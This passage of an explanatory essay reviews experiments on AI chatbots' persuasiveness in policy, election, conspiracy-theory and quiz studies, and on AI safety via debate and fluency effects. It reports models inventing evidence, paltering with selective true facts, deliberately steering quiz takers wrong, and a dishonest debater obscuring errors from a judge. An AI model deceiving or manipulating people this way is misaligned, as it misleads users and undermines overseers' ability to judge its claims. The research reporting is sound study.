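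Personalisation mattered much less than many people feared. Salvi and colleagues observe in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) that most scholars believe in the power of microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to individuals or groups. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring, in which a model might receive a person's age, party and politics, as well as the reasons they had given for their opinion. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as one point in any experiment.

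When the researchers trained all the models in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. But two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, and they were probably the same size and differed in the later training OpenAI gave them. So a company can change how persuasive its chatbot is through a routine update, even without meaning to.

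The researchers also trained for persuasion directly, by building a program that looked at a dozen or more possible replies and picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This is a small version of the trial-and-error search that people worry about AI companies doing. The program added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download, and it made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much. One round of this search clearly helped, but it did not find vastly better messages.

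Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot that combined the most persuasive design choices would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at first.

### Persuasion and accuracy

That maximally persuasive chatbot would also get a lot wrong. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims made under the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent under average ones. GPT-4o shows the same trade-off. When the March 2025 version was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. It was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

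These scores come from another language model, which searched the web and rated each claim from 0 to 100. Anything over 50 counted as accurate, which is a low bar. The model's ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the same claims, which should ease some doubts about using one AI to check another. Across all the conversations, it judged 81 per cent of claims accurate.

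The chatbots' false claims do not seem to be what made them persuasive. The researchers tested this by telling one model to make things up. It made slightly more false claims than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use information, but was no more persuasive. False claims also had no additional persuasive effect once the total number of claims was taken into account. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, one of the senior researchers: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The falsehoods look more like a by-product of having to make many claims. A model that needs 25 facts for one side of an argument may have only 15 good ones, and will probably fill the remaining places with whatever sounds right, which is close to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit.

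Readers don't seem to notice false claims. In the experiments of 2026, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with people's sense that the persuader, human or AI, had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). False claims were as closely associated as true ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. This counts against Mercier's theory of open vigilance, at least for claims that readers can't check during the conversation. People may be quite good at judging whether a stranger is competent and well-meaning, but still not know specific facts such as how many hospital beds Britain had in 2010.

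Rand also points out, in a press release that The Good Men Project reprinted, that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". This is called paltering, and a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find no errors.

The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may not be inevitable. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people, the models became almost five percentage points more accurate and stayed about as persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some chatbots were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A company could probably build a persuasive and fairly truthful chatbot, but it would have to reward accuracy as well as persuasion.

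### Elections in three countries

The other study of December 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* by Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues, tested whether a chatbot could change people's choice of candidate. In the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, Czarnek told Science in Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they instructed the model to be positive, respectful and factual and to acknowledge the other person's views.

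In the United States, 2,306 people took part. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025) put this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved less. Smithsonian Magazine reports a shift of more than two points, while The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, reports 1.51. The shift was about ten points in both Canada, with 1,530 participants, and Poland, with 2,118.

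Rand, who worked on both December papers, told Scientific American that the results go against the common belief that political views are exceedingly hard to change. The American result does so only slightly. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 toward Harris will still vote for Trump. The American effect is also less than half the effect chatbots had on policy questions, which fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns do better on single issues than with candidates. But four points in six minutes is much more than leaflets achieve, and ten points in Canada and Poland could matter in a close race if enough undecided voters had such a conversation. Americans had probably heard most of what there was to say about Trump by the autumn of 2024. Canadians and Poles may have had more to learn about their candidates, though the experiments don't settle that.

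The chatbots made mistakes here too, and made more of them for one side than the other. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that a model may have more information about one side of politics. It can then spread more falsehoods for one candidate than for the other, even when instructed to tell the truth. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have put them on their guard, so voters who didn't know might be persuaded more. But in real life, people who dislike arguing about politics with a chatbot can close the window.

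### How much of the effect lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in one of the 2025 experiments on policy retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift. In the American election study, about a third remained after more than a month. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate the same policy proposals again, and 2,782 did so. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

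Most of the effect of a fifteen-minute conversation with a chatbot therefore wears off, which should reassure anyone who fears that a single conversation could change public opinion for good. It is less reassuring when people decide straight afterwards, because a voter who talks to a chatbot on the eve of an election, or a café owner who signs his lease that afternoon, has no time to drift back. Nobody has yet shown what happens to people who talk to the same chatbot every day. Repeated conversations might renew the effect, or people might get used to them.

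### Why the reviews found no difference

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give a much less dramatic picture. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023) pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found that AI was about as persuasive as humans overall. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that, in their results, AI did as well as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour but worse at changing intentions.

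Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at language models. They found seven studies that met their standards, with 17,422 people and 12 separate comparisons between a model and human persuaders. To combine studies that had used different scales, they calculated

g = (average with AI − average with humans) ÷ standard deviation,

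with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If it is about 25 points on a 100-point scale, as it might be for a political question, then a *g* of 0.1 means a lead of 2.5 points for the AI. Their estimate was 0.02, or half a point. The margin of error ran from about one point in favour of the humans to a little over two in favour of the machines. Even allowing for the rough conversion, that leaves no room for a typical lead of five or six points.

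The disagreement is partly due to the age of the models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, and their studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. Huang and Wang's review is older still and covers technologies such as virtual assistants and robot journalists. When Hölbling and colleagues added their studies in order of date, AI started out slightly less persuasive than people and caught up. Chatbots have improved a good deal since then, and the experiments against debaters used models up to a year newer.

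The format probably matters as much. Seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single written message, which in five cases was under 200 words long. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations between 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than messages of about that length. A short message also removes the advantage that seems to make chatbots win, because a model and a person can make about the same number of claims in 200 words. On this reading, the meta-analysis is fairly consistent with the tie between the slower chatbot and the coached debaters.

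Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message from the same kind of model. However, their experiments were small enough that they could have missed a difference of three points. Hölbling and colleagues report a large advantage for conversation after allowing for the model and the subject, but their calculation has five explanatory factors and is based on only 12 results. They warn against relying on the calculation, which also makes GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, a result that is hard to believe.

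The skill of the human opponents can't explain the disagreement, because AI only matched amateurs in one set of experiments and later beat experts. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that messages from early models shifted views on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. A member of the team told Stanford University (2025) that these messages were "about as persuasive as those developed by people", but those people were online workers, not professional writers.

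There had been a hint of this with GPT-4. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, asked professional political consultants to write messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and rigged elections. They showed either these or GPT-4's messages to 4,955 Americans, who each read only one message on each issue. GPT-4's messages were more persuasive by two or three points overall. This advantage came entirely from messages that suited the political right, including the message that American elections are rigged, while the consultants did about as well on messages that suited the left. The mixed result may reflect which consultants took part as much as GPT-4's ability to persuade.

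A more recent attempt at a meta-analysis produced an estimate in favour of AI. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, built an AI system that finds studies, extracts their results and combines them, and tested it on the question Hölbling and colleagues had asked. The system chose eight studies and estimated a *g* of 0.143, or about 3.6 points if the standard deviation is 25. The researchers call this broadly similar to the earlier estimate because the two are within 0.2 of each other, but by that standard "no difference" and "clearly better" would count as the same result. The system also mistakenly included a study that measured whether people liked the messages, not whether they changed their minds. Its estimate justifies little more than repeating the review properly with newer studies.

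### Outside the experiment

The most serious limit on these results is that the participants had signed up for the experiments and were paid to take part. A typical conversation with a debater or a chatbot lasted 14 minutes, and very few voters will give a campaign that much attention. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as perhaps the most important constraint on persuasion by AI. However, they also note that their participants could collect the full payment after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. Some people evidently enjoy arguing about politics with a machine, even if most would never start such a conversation.

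The experiments also measured the effect of a persuader with no opponent. In an election each side has its own advocates, and a voter who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot one day might talk to a pro-Trump one the next. If both were equally persuasive, much of their influence might cancel out. The experiments may be closer to what happens when someone takes a private question to the only chatbot they use.

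Volunteers may also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who has spent 15 minutes hearing that Britain should build more reactors can guess which way her answer is supposed to change. The control group doesn't fix this, because nobody tried to persuade its members. Comparing chatbots with human persuaders is safer, since both should benefit equally from volunteers' politeness. The chatbots' lead over the debaters is therefore more trustworthy than the 13 points, although the part of the effect that lasted for months is hard to explain as politeness.

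All the conversations in the contests with human experts were in writing. American campaigns do send billions of text messages in each election cycle, but canvassers at the door can also use their faces and voices, and friends can draw on years of trust. Human persuaders may be at their weakest when typing to strangers. The experiments also hid the persuader's motives, and a chatbot that openly belonged to a campaign might meet resistance like that which DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they warned people of bias. Except for a covert experiment on Reddit, researchers have rarely observed chatbots arguing with people who hadn't agreed to be in a study.

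Changing someone's opinion is different from changing what they do about it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another of their own studies, which found that AI's effects on attitudes and on real political actions could be unrelated, and that conversations full of information did less to get people to act. The gifts to Save the Children show that a chatbot can get people to act when doing so costs a few pence. The election experiments asked people which candidate they preferred and how they intended to vote, and people can state an intention on a survey without acting on it.

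## Experiments in which AI argues for false claims

Experiments on policies and candidates can't test Aristotle's belief in a truth advantage, because neither side of those arguments is plainly false. A proper test needs a claim whose truth is fairly well settled and a persuader who argues both sides equally hard. People are not ideal for this, since someone who knows he is defending a falsehood may do it half-heartedly. A language model can argue either side at the same length and speed, provided it agrees to argue the false one at all. A single number then gives the result:

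truth advantage = shift towards the truth when the model argues for it − shift towards the falsehood when the model argues for that.

A clearly positive number would support Aristotle. A number near zero would mean that the machine misleads people as well as it informs them.

Researchers tested whether AI could correct false beliefs before they tested whether it could promote them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo try to talk more than 2,000 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. This was encouraging, because many psychologists had thought such beliefs almost immune to evidence. But the model only argued against the theories, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have been as persuasive arguing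 for them.

### The same chatbot for and against a conspiracy theory

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 3,996 Americans in total, of whether AI can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In the first three, each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Common choices included the assassination of President Kennedy, the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and election fraud. A language model read the descriptions and asked people to try again if they clearly believed or rejected the theory. The researchers analysed only people who then rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of them talked with a version of GPT-4o, chosen at random, that argued either for or against the theory, and could send it up to ten messages.

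Using people who are unsure makes the comparison fairer. Believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, so if a test tried to persuade believers out of the theory and sceptics into it, any difference in the results could come from the people rather than the arguments. People near the middle also have about as much room to move in either direction. But we can learn little from the results about people who start out thinking the theory is absurd.

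Study 1 used a model from which the research organisation FAR.AI had removed almost all the guardrails, the training and rules that make a model refuse or limit certain requests. The instructions explicitly allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between these effects could be due to chance, so the study found no clear truth advantage on average.

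One participant started out 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot agreed at once. It cited supposedly classified documents and claimed that independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. It then raised the damage to health and the lack of public consent, and sympathised with the participant's growing anger. By the end the participant was 99 per cent sure and was calling on everyone to stand up and demand change.

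When the model argued for a theory, 7 per cent of people shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 16 per cent when it argued against one. Smaller shifts were more common when it argued for the theory. The chatbot thus convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number to give one up almost completely. True claims may have a persuasive advantage that the averages hide, but the difference could also come partly from the scale. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and the average starting point was slightly above the middle.

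The averages are also somewhat uncertain because the study had no control group. Both figures are changes from people's own first ratings. If ratings would have fallen by two points anyway, perhaps because writing a theory out makes it seem weaker, the true effects would be nearer 15.6 points up and 10.1 down. An upward drift of the same size would shift the comparison about as much in favour of the truth. But drift can't explain the main finding, since the two groups ended up more than 25 points apart and only the chatbot's side of the argument differed.

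In Study 2, Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o. It argued for the theories just as readily, and OpenAI's guardrails made no measurable difference to the results. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against one. However, the researchers used the service that OpenAI sells to software developers, and their instructions described the conversation as research on persuasion. A member of the public who typed the same request into ChatGPT might have been refused more often. But anyone building a system to persuade people would probably use the developers' service too.

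People also preferred the chatbot that had misled them. In Study 1 they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They thought it gave them more new information, and they found it less adversarial and no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among those who had been misled. Study 2 had the same pattern of results. One sentence in the July 2026 version of the paper says that the truthful chatbot was rated higher when the studies were pooled, but this conflicts with the abstract, the discussion and the results of Studies 1 and 2.

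The most likely explanation is that people had picked theories they half believed, so one chatbot agreed with their suspicions and the other contradicted them. A company that trained chatbots on user ratings like these without checking any facts would be rewarding the model that had lied.

### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

The 818 people in Study 3 also talked to the standard GPT-4o, but this time the researchers instructed it to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence". They checked whether it followed this instruction by scoring its factual claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, using much the same method as Hackenburg and colleagues. The average conversation contained about 40 claims.

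| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against (points) | Accuracy of claims, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 70 and 79 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 and 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.2 | 90 and 91 |

Adding one instruction cut the rise in belief by more than half but barely changed the fall. By the formula above, the truth advantage rose from roughly zero to nearly seven points.

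Costello and colleagues set out the chance of a successful deception as

P(AI deceives a person) = P(AI acts deceptively) × P(AI persuades the person, given that it acts deceptively).

The instruction reduced the average rise in belief in two ways. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed. It often began on the theory's side but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by about 14 points in these conversations. We can calculate that it rose by an average of about 8 points in the other 85 per cent, well below the 11.9 of Study 2. So about half of the improvement came from the model changing sides, and the other half from its making a weaker case when it didn't.

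The researchers also made a stricter comparison, limited to theories that the model would have argued for or against. Arguing against the theory still moved people about 3 points further than arguing for it. This is the paper's cleanest evidence that the truth has an advantage in persuasion, though the advantage is modest.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The subjects may explain the difference. Most British policy debates have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a model gains little by inventing more. Far fewer true facts suggest that the American government carried out the attacks of 11 September, and a model that has to stay accurate may soon run short of them. If so, the true side has an advantage when most of the facts support it and speakers have to be accurate, but a speaker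 who is free to invent facts can make up the shortage.

The instruction does not protect people from someone who wants to deceive them, because that person writes the instructions. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept rather than a robust safeguard. It would be more useful against accidental harm, since a company could build it into a chatbot that millions of people use for ordinary questions.

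### How a chatbot misleads with the truth

The model raised belief in conspiracy theories even when its claims scored 90 for accuracy. The researchers attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A model barred from fabricating evidence can still choose which facts to mention, leave out their context, or put two of them side by side to suggest something false.

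A chatbot could mislead people about the Kennedy assassination with a statement that a fact-checker would mark true. It could report that in 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Kennedy had probably died as the result of a conspiracy. It could leave out that the committee relied heavily on a police sound recording, and that in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the supposed gunshots on the recording came about a minute after the real ones.

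Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations in each study in which the model's claims in favour of a theory were most accurate. Belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies. Persuasion therefore did not depend on many false statements, but this comparison is weaker than the main experiment because people were not randomly assigned to accurate conversations. The accuracy of the model's claims varied with the subject, so some of the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with some truth in them. A person who comes to take such a theory more seriously has not necessarily been fooled. The researchers note that not all conspiracy theories are false.

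When the researchers told the model to be accurate in Study 3, the average score of its claims for the theories rose from 77 to 90. It must therefore have been able to avoid many of its falsehoods in Study 2, and had made them because it was trying to win. The researchers describe this as deception that is at least partly "volitional". Even if a program has no will, the distinction matters in practice, because falsehoods of this kind can be reduced by changing the model's instructions, without giving it the better information that it would need if it were ignorant.

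### Undoing the damage

Everyone the chatbot had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory then went through a correction. A screen told them that the AI might have given them false information, and they had to answer questions to show they had understood. A second chatbot, which had the full earlier conversation, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In Study 1, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to nearly 6 points below its starting level. In Study 2, belief ended about 3 points below its starting level.

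The correction more than reversed the damage, but under conditions that rarely exist outside a laboratory. Participants received it within minutes, were told that the first speaker had been deceiving them, and got a reply to exactly what that speaker had said. Most people who pick up a false belief from a chatbot will never be corrected by anyone who has read the conversation.

The correction also did less good than hearing the truth in the first place. Among people who had talked only to the chatbot that argued against their theory, belief ended up 12 points below where it started, twice the drop among those who had been misled and then corrected. Because the researchers could not ethically send anyone home uncorrected, the study can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The drop in belief in the 2024 study lasted for two months, while in one of the experiments on policy questions,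 more than half of the shift wore off within a month. A false belief about a conspiracy might similarly persist or fade, or it might grow if the person looked for similar claims online.

### Newer models, and what people would post

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and in their fourth study Costello and colleagues tested four newer models. These behaved differently from one another, so the GPT-4o results may not apply to other chatbots. Companies also have less excuse for models that argue for falsehoods, because the differences suggest that this behavior doesn't simply come with the technology.

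The chatbots had a weaker effect on people's willingness to post about a theory than on their belief in it. This is mildly reassuring, because conspiracy theories spread when people share them. Reputation may be part of the reason. In *Why do so few people share fake news? It hurts their reputation* (2022), Altay, Hacquin and Mercier found that people lose trust in a source that shares false stories. Someone whose belief in a theory about vaccines has risen from 50 to 64 might well keep quiet about it at work but still skip a vaccination without telling anyone.

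### A quiz with money at stake

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, used quiz questions, whose answers are easier to settle than whether a conspiracy theory is true. They recruited 1,242 Americans and had some of them answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The most accurate won £10 on top of a £5 fee. Some people took the quiz alone, while others exchanged messages about each question with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most persuasive humans could also win £10.

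For each question, a computer decided at random whether the persuader should steer the quiz taker towards the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers could not look anything up, and knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. Some questions were ordinary trivia. Some paired a true answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incan or the fictitious "Shiamesh" civilisation had no written language. Others asked about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks' time, and the researchers marked these after the two weeks had passed.

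People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. When Claude steered them towards the right answer they got 82 per cent, and when it steered them towards the wrong one they got 55 per cent, 15 points lower than people working alone. The human persuaders moved people less in both directions, to 78 and 62 per cent.

Claude's lies lowered people's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points more than its honest advice raised it, but that difference could be due to chance. It also depends on which questions are counted. When nearly everyone already knows an answer, honest advice can't raise accuracy much, but a lie can lower it a lot. When Schoenegger and colleagues removed the 12 questions that more than 90 per cent of people had answered correctly on their own, honest advice raised accuracy by 15.3 points and lies lowered it by 10.9. When they removed the forecasting questions instead,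 honest advice raised accuracy by about 14 points and lies lowered it by about 19. The results are therefore consistent with a small advantage for truth, a small disadvantage or none, and rule out only a large one.

Claude was honest on about half the questions and dishonest on the rest, so its help and harm roughly cancelled out. The people it advised were right about 69 per cent of the time, no better than those who took the quiz alone. More worryingly, they were also more confident in their answers, at 79 per cent on average compared with 67 per cent for those who took it alone.

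People became harder for Claude to persuade as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly a point with each question, while the humans' success stayed steady. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people may have started to notice patterns in how Claude argued, or that the novelty may have worn off. About 91 per cent of those who talked to Claude realised it was an AI. These results give some support to Mercier's idea that listeners are vigilant, although at the tenth question people still followed Claude slightly more often than they followed the human persuaders.

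Quiz questions also make persuasion easier than usual, because almost nobody minds changing their opinion about who swam the English Channel, and people in the experiment had no way of checking. A voter or a patient often has stronger views and can at least search for a second source. However, Claude misled people without any tampering, even though they stood to lose money and Anthropic advertises its concern with safety.

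### When nobody knows the facts yet

If the truth has an advantage because more evidence supports it, that advantage should shrink in the first days after a shocking event, when there is hardly any evidence to cite. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed data from 472 people in the first and 1,042 in the second, all of whom already suspected a conspiracy.

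Half of these people talked to a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and a quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. The conversation about the conspiracy lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points in both experiments, compared with the debate about pets. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by about 6 points.

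Because almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, Gemini relied less on evidence and reasoning than GPT had in earlier conversations about old conspiracy theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked people what would change their minds and advised them to look for reliable sources. More information was available after Kirk's death, and Gemini's approach was then closer to GPT's.

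In 34 conversations meant to correct people's false beliefs, Gemini produced the false claim that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered. Language models learn from text collected before their release, so a model without adequate information about a recent event may describe it as a rumour.

The experiments also show why moving people away from a conspiracy theory doesn't always move them towards the truth. Advice to be patient and wait for reliable sources would sound just as sensible if there really had been a plot. The researchers say one would hope such conversations fail when a conspiracy is real, at least if evidence of it is available. Such evidence is often unavailable in the first week. A government with something to hide could use the same chatbot, and the public would have no quick way to distinguish this from honest use.

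Evidence of lasting effects was mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman near him. People who had talked to Gemini about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about this second incident. But in the Kirk experiment, talking to Gemini had no detectable effect on what people believed about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later. It seemed to lower belief in conspiracy theories in general by about 3 points, but this effect was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for who had returned for the second survey.

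More people also left these conversations than left the other groups. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left while Gemini was arguing with them or soon after, compared with 3 in the group that talked about pets. The researchers sensibly counted the people who left as unchanged. Outside a paid study, many more would presumably leave, and they would be less likely to leave a chatbot that agreed with them.

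### Whether hearing both sides helps

In all these experiments, people heard one advocate at a time. The bank manager in Adams's novel could have protected himself by asking what the program would have written for the opposite decision, and some AI researchers want to ask that question routinely. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two copies of a model argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than either. Each copy can attack what the other has said. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that copy.

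They hoped that it would usually be harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a liar has to defend every step of an argument while an honest opponent only has to find one bad step. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single point the judge can check.

This hope has a mathematical version. A judge with limited time who only checks a written proof can settle problems in a class called NP, which includes the problem of choosing persuasive facts that Wojtowicz described. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge who watches a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. For example, to prove that White can force a win within 40 moves in a board game such as chess, a lone expert would have to write out an answer to everything Black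 might do, which could fill a library. If a second expert plays Black, the judge only has to watch one game. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake at the last step, and people don't meet those assumptions.

The best-known test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. Language models that had access to a long story debated questions about it before judges who could not see the text. Each debater argued for one of two answers and could quote passages, and software marked the quotations that actually appeared in the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the opposite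 of what one would fear from a single persuasive chatbot.

Part of the improvement could have come from getting information, whoever supplied it. Michael and colleagues (2023) had tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with people instead of models as debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, so having an opponent helps beyond the extra facts it provides.

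Stories are an easy test, however, because the text contains the answer and genuine quotations rule out invented evidence, much as the accuracy instruction did for GPT-4o. Public controversies have no such text. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one AI adviser or two that disagreed. Debate made people about 10 percentage points more accurate than a single adviser did. People with mainstream views about the pandemic gained about 15 points, but sceptics, who had the most to correct, gained only about 5.

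Some earlier tests found no benefit from debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people written arguments for two competing answers to hard questions about a passage, and these readers did no better than people who had seen no arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of rebuttals, which didn't help either. People wrote the arguments, and the readers had little time with the passage, so the results may not apply to a long exchange between today's models. They do show that presenting both cases isn't enough by itself. A second case may only add to the confusion if the reader can't tell which one is sound.

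Barnes and Christiano described a deeper difficulty in 2020, after experiments with human debaters on physics problems. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that nobody, including its author, knows where the mistake is. An honest opponent can only say that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell which opponent is honest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes debate rules meant to prevent this. Its proof holds only if the answer doesn't depend on tiny errors in judging how likely each step is to be true. The café plan might not meet that condition, since a small mistake about how many passers-by will stop for coffee decides whether the owner can pay his rent.

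## Experiments on whether good writing hides weak ideas

A debater chooses both what to say and how to say it, so we can't tell from the result of a debate how much the delivery contributed. To find out, researchers keep the content the same and vary the delivery, or have someone judge the content separately. They did this with human speakers decades before chatbots existed.

### An empty lecture and easy reading

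In the early 1970s Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor and introduced him to an audience as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He knew nothing about the topic of his lecture, game theory in the education of doctors. They had coached him to fill the time with contradictions, invented words and jokes, and to answer questions the same way. Fifty-five people, mostly mental health professionals and educators, saw the lecture in person or on film. They generally rated it well, and one claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

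This was a weak experiment because nobody heard the same actor give a lecture with real content. Ware and Reed Williams added that comparison in 1975. They filmed lectures that covered many, some or few of the same teaching points, each delivered once with enthusiasm and humour and once without. Students' ratings of the dull lectures depended on how much the lectures covered, but their ratings of the lively ones hardly did. In 1982 Abrami, Leventhal and Perry reviewed a dozen such experiments and found that liveliness had a large effect on ratings and a small one on how much students learned, while content mattered more for learning than for ratings.

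Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students in 2014. These students also rated Dr Fox well, replicating the basic result. But when Peer and Babad asked whether they had learned anything, the students generally said they had not. This is less alarming than the usual version of the story, in which students mistake an empty lecture for a substantive one.

Other psychologists have studied processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. The best-established finding in the area is that repetition has a similar effect, probably because familiar sentences are easier to process. Many laboratories have found that people rate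 a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, sometimes even when they know it is false. The effect of colour is smaller and has been less consistent.

In a related 2007 study, Adam Alter and colleagues reported that students solved trick questions better in a font that was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think. But when Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 attempts to repeat this, with more than 7,000 people, the font made no difference. Making text harder to read is therefore unlikely to help people spot a bad argument.

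Readers can also learn to interpret fluency differently. Christian Unkelbach (2007) had people practice on statements that were mostly false when they were easy to read, and they then began to treat easy reading as a sign of falsehood. If readers came to associate polished prose with empty chatbot answers, they might likewise start to hold it against a writer.

These experiments used single statements, which contain no reasoning. A 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues came closer to testing whether good writing hides weak ideas. It asked people to judge good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant sentence about the brain added. The extra sentence made people without expertise like the bad explanations much better, but had little effect on how they rated the good ones. Experts in neuroscience were not fooled. Later experiments have confirmed that such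 sentences make explanations more appealing, although in some of them the good explanations gained as well.

### Leniency and discernment

It matters whether better writing helps good explanations as much as bad ones. In an invented example, a reader receives 50 sound arguments and 50 weak ones. She accepts 40 of the sound ones and 10 of the weak ones, so 80 per cent of what she accepts is sound. Someone then polishes the prose of all 100 without changing the reasoning. She now accepts 46 sound arguments and 25 weak ones, so the sound share falls to 46 out of 71, or about 65 per cent.

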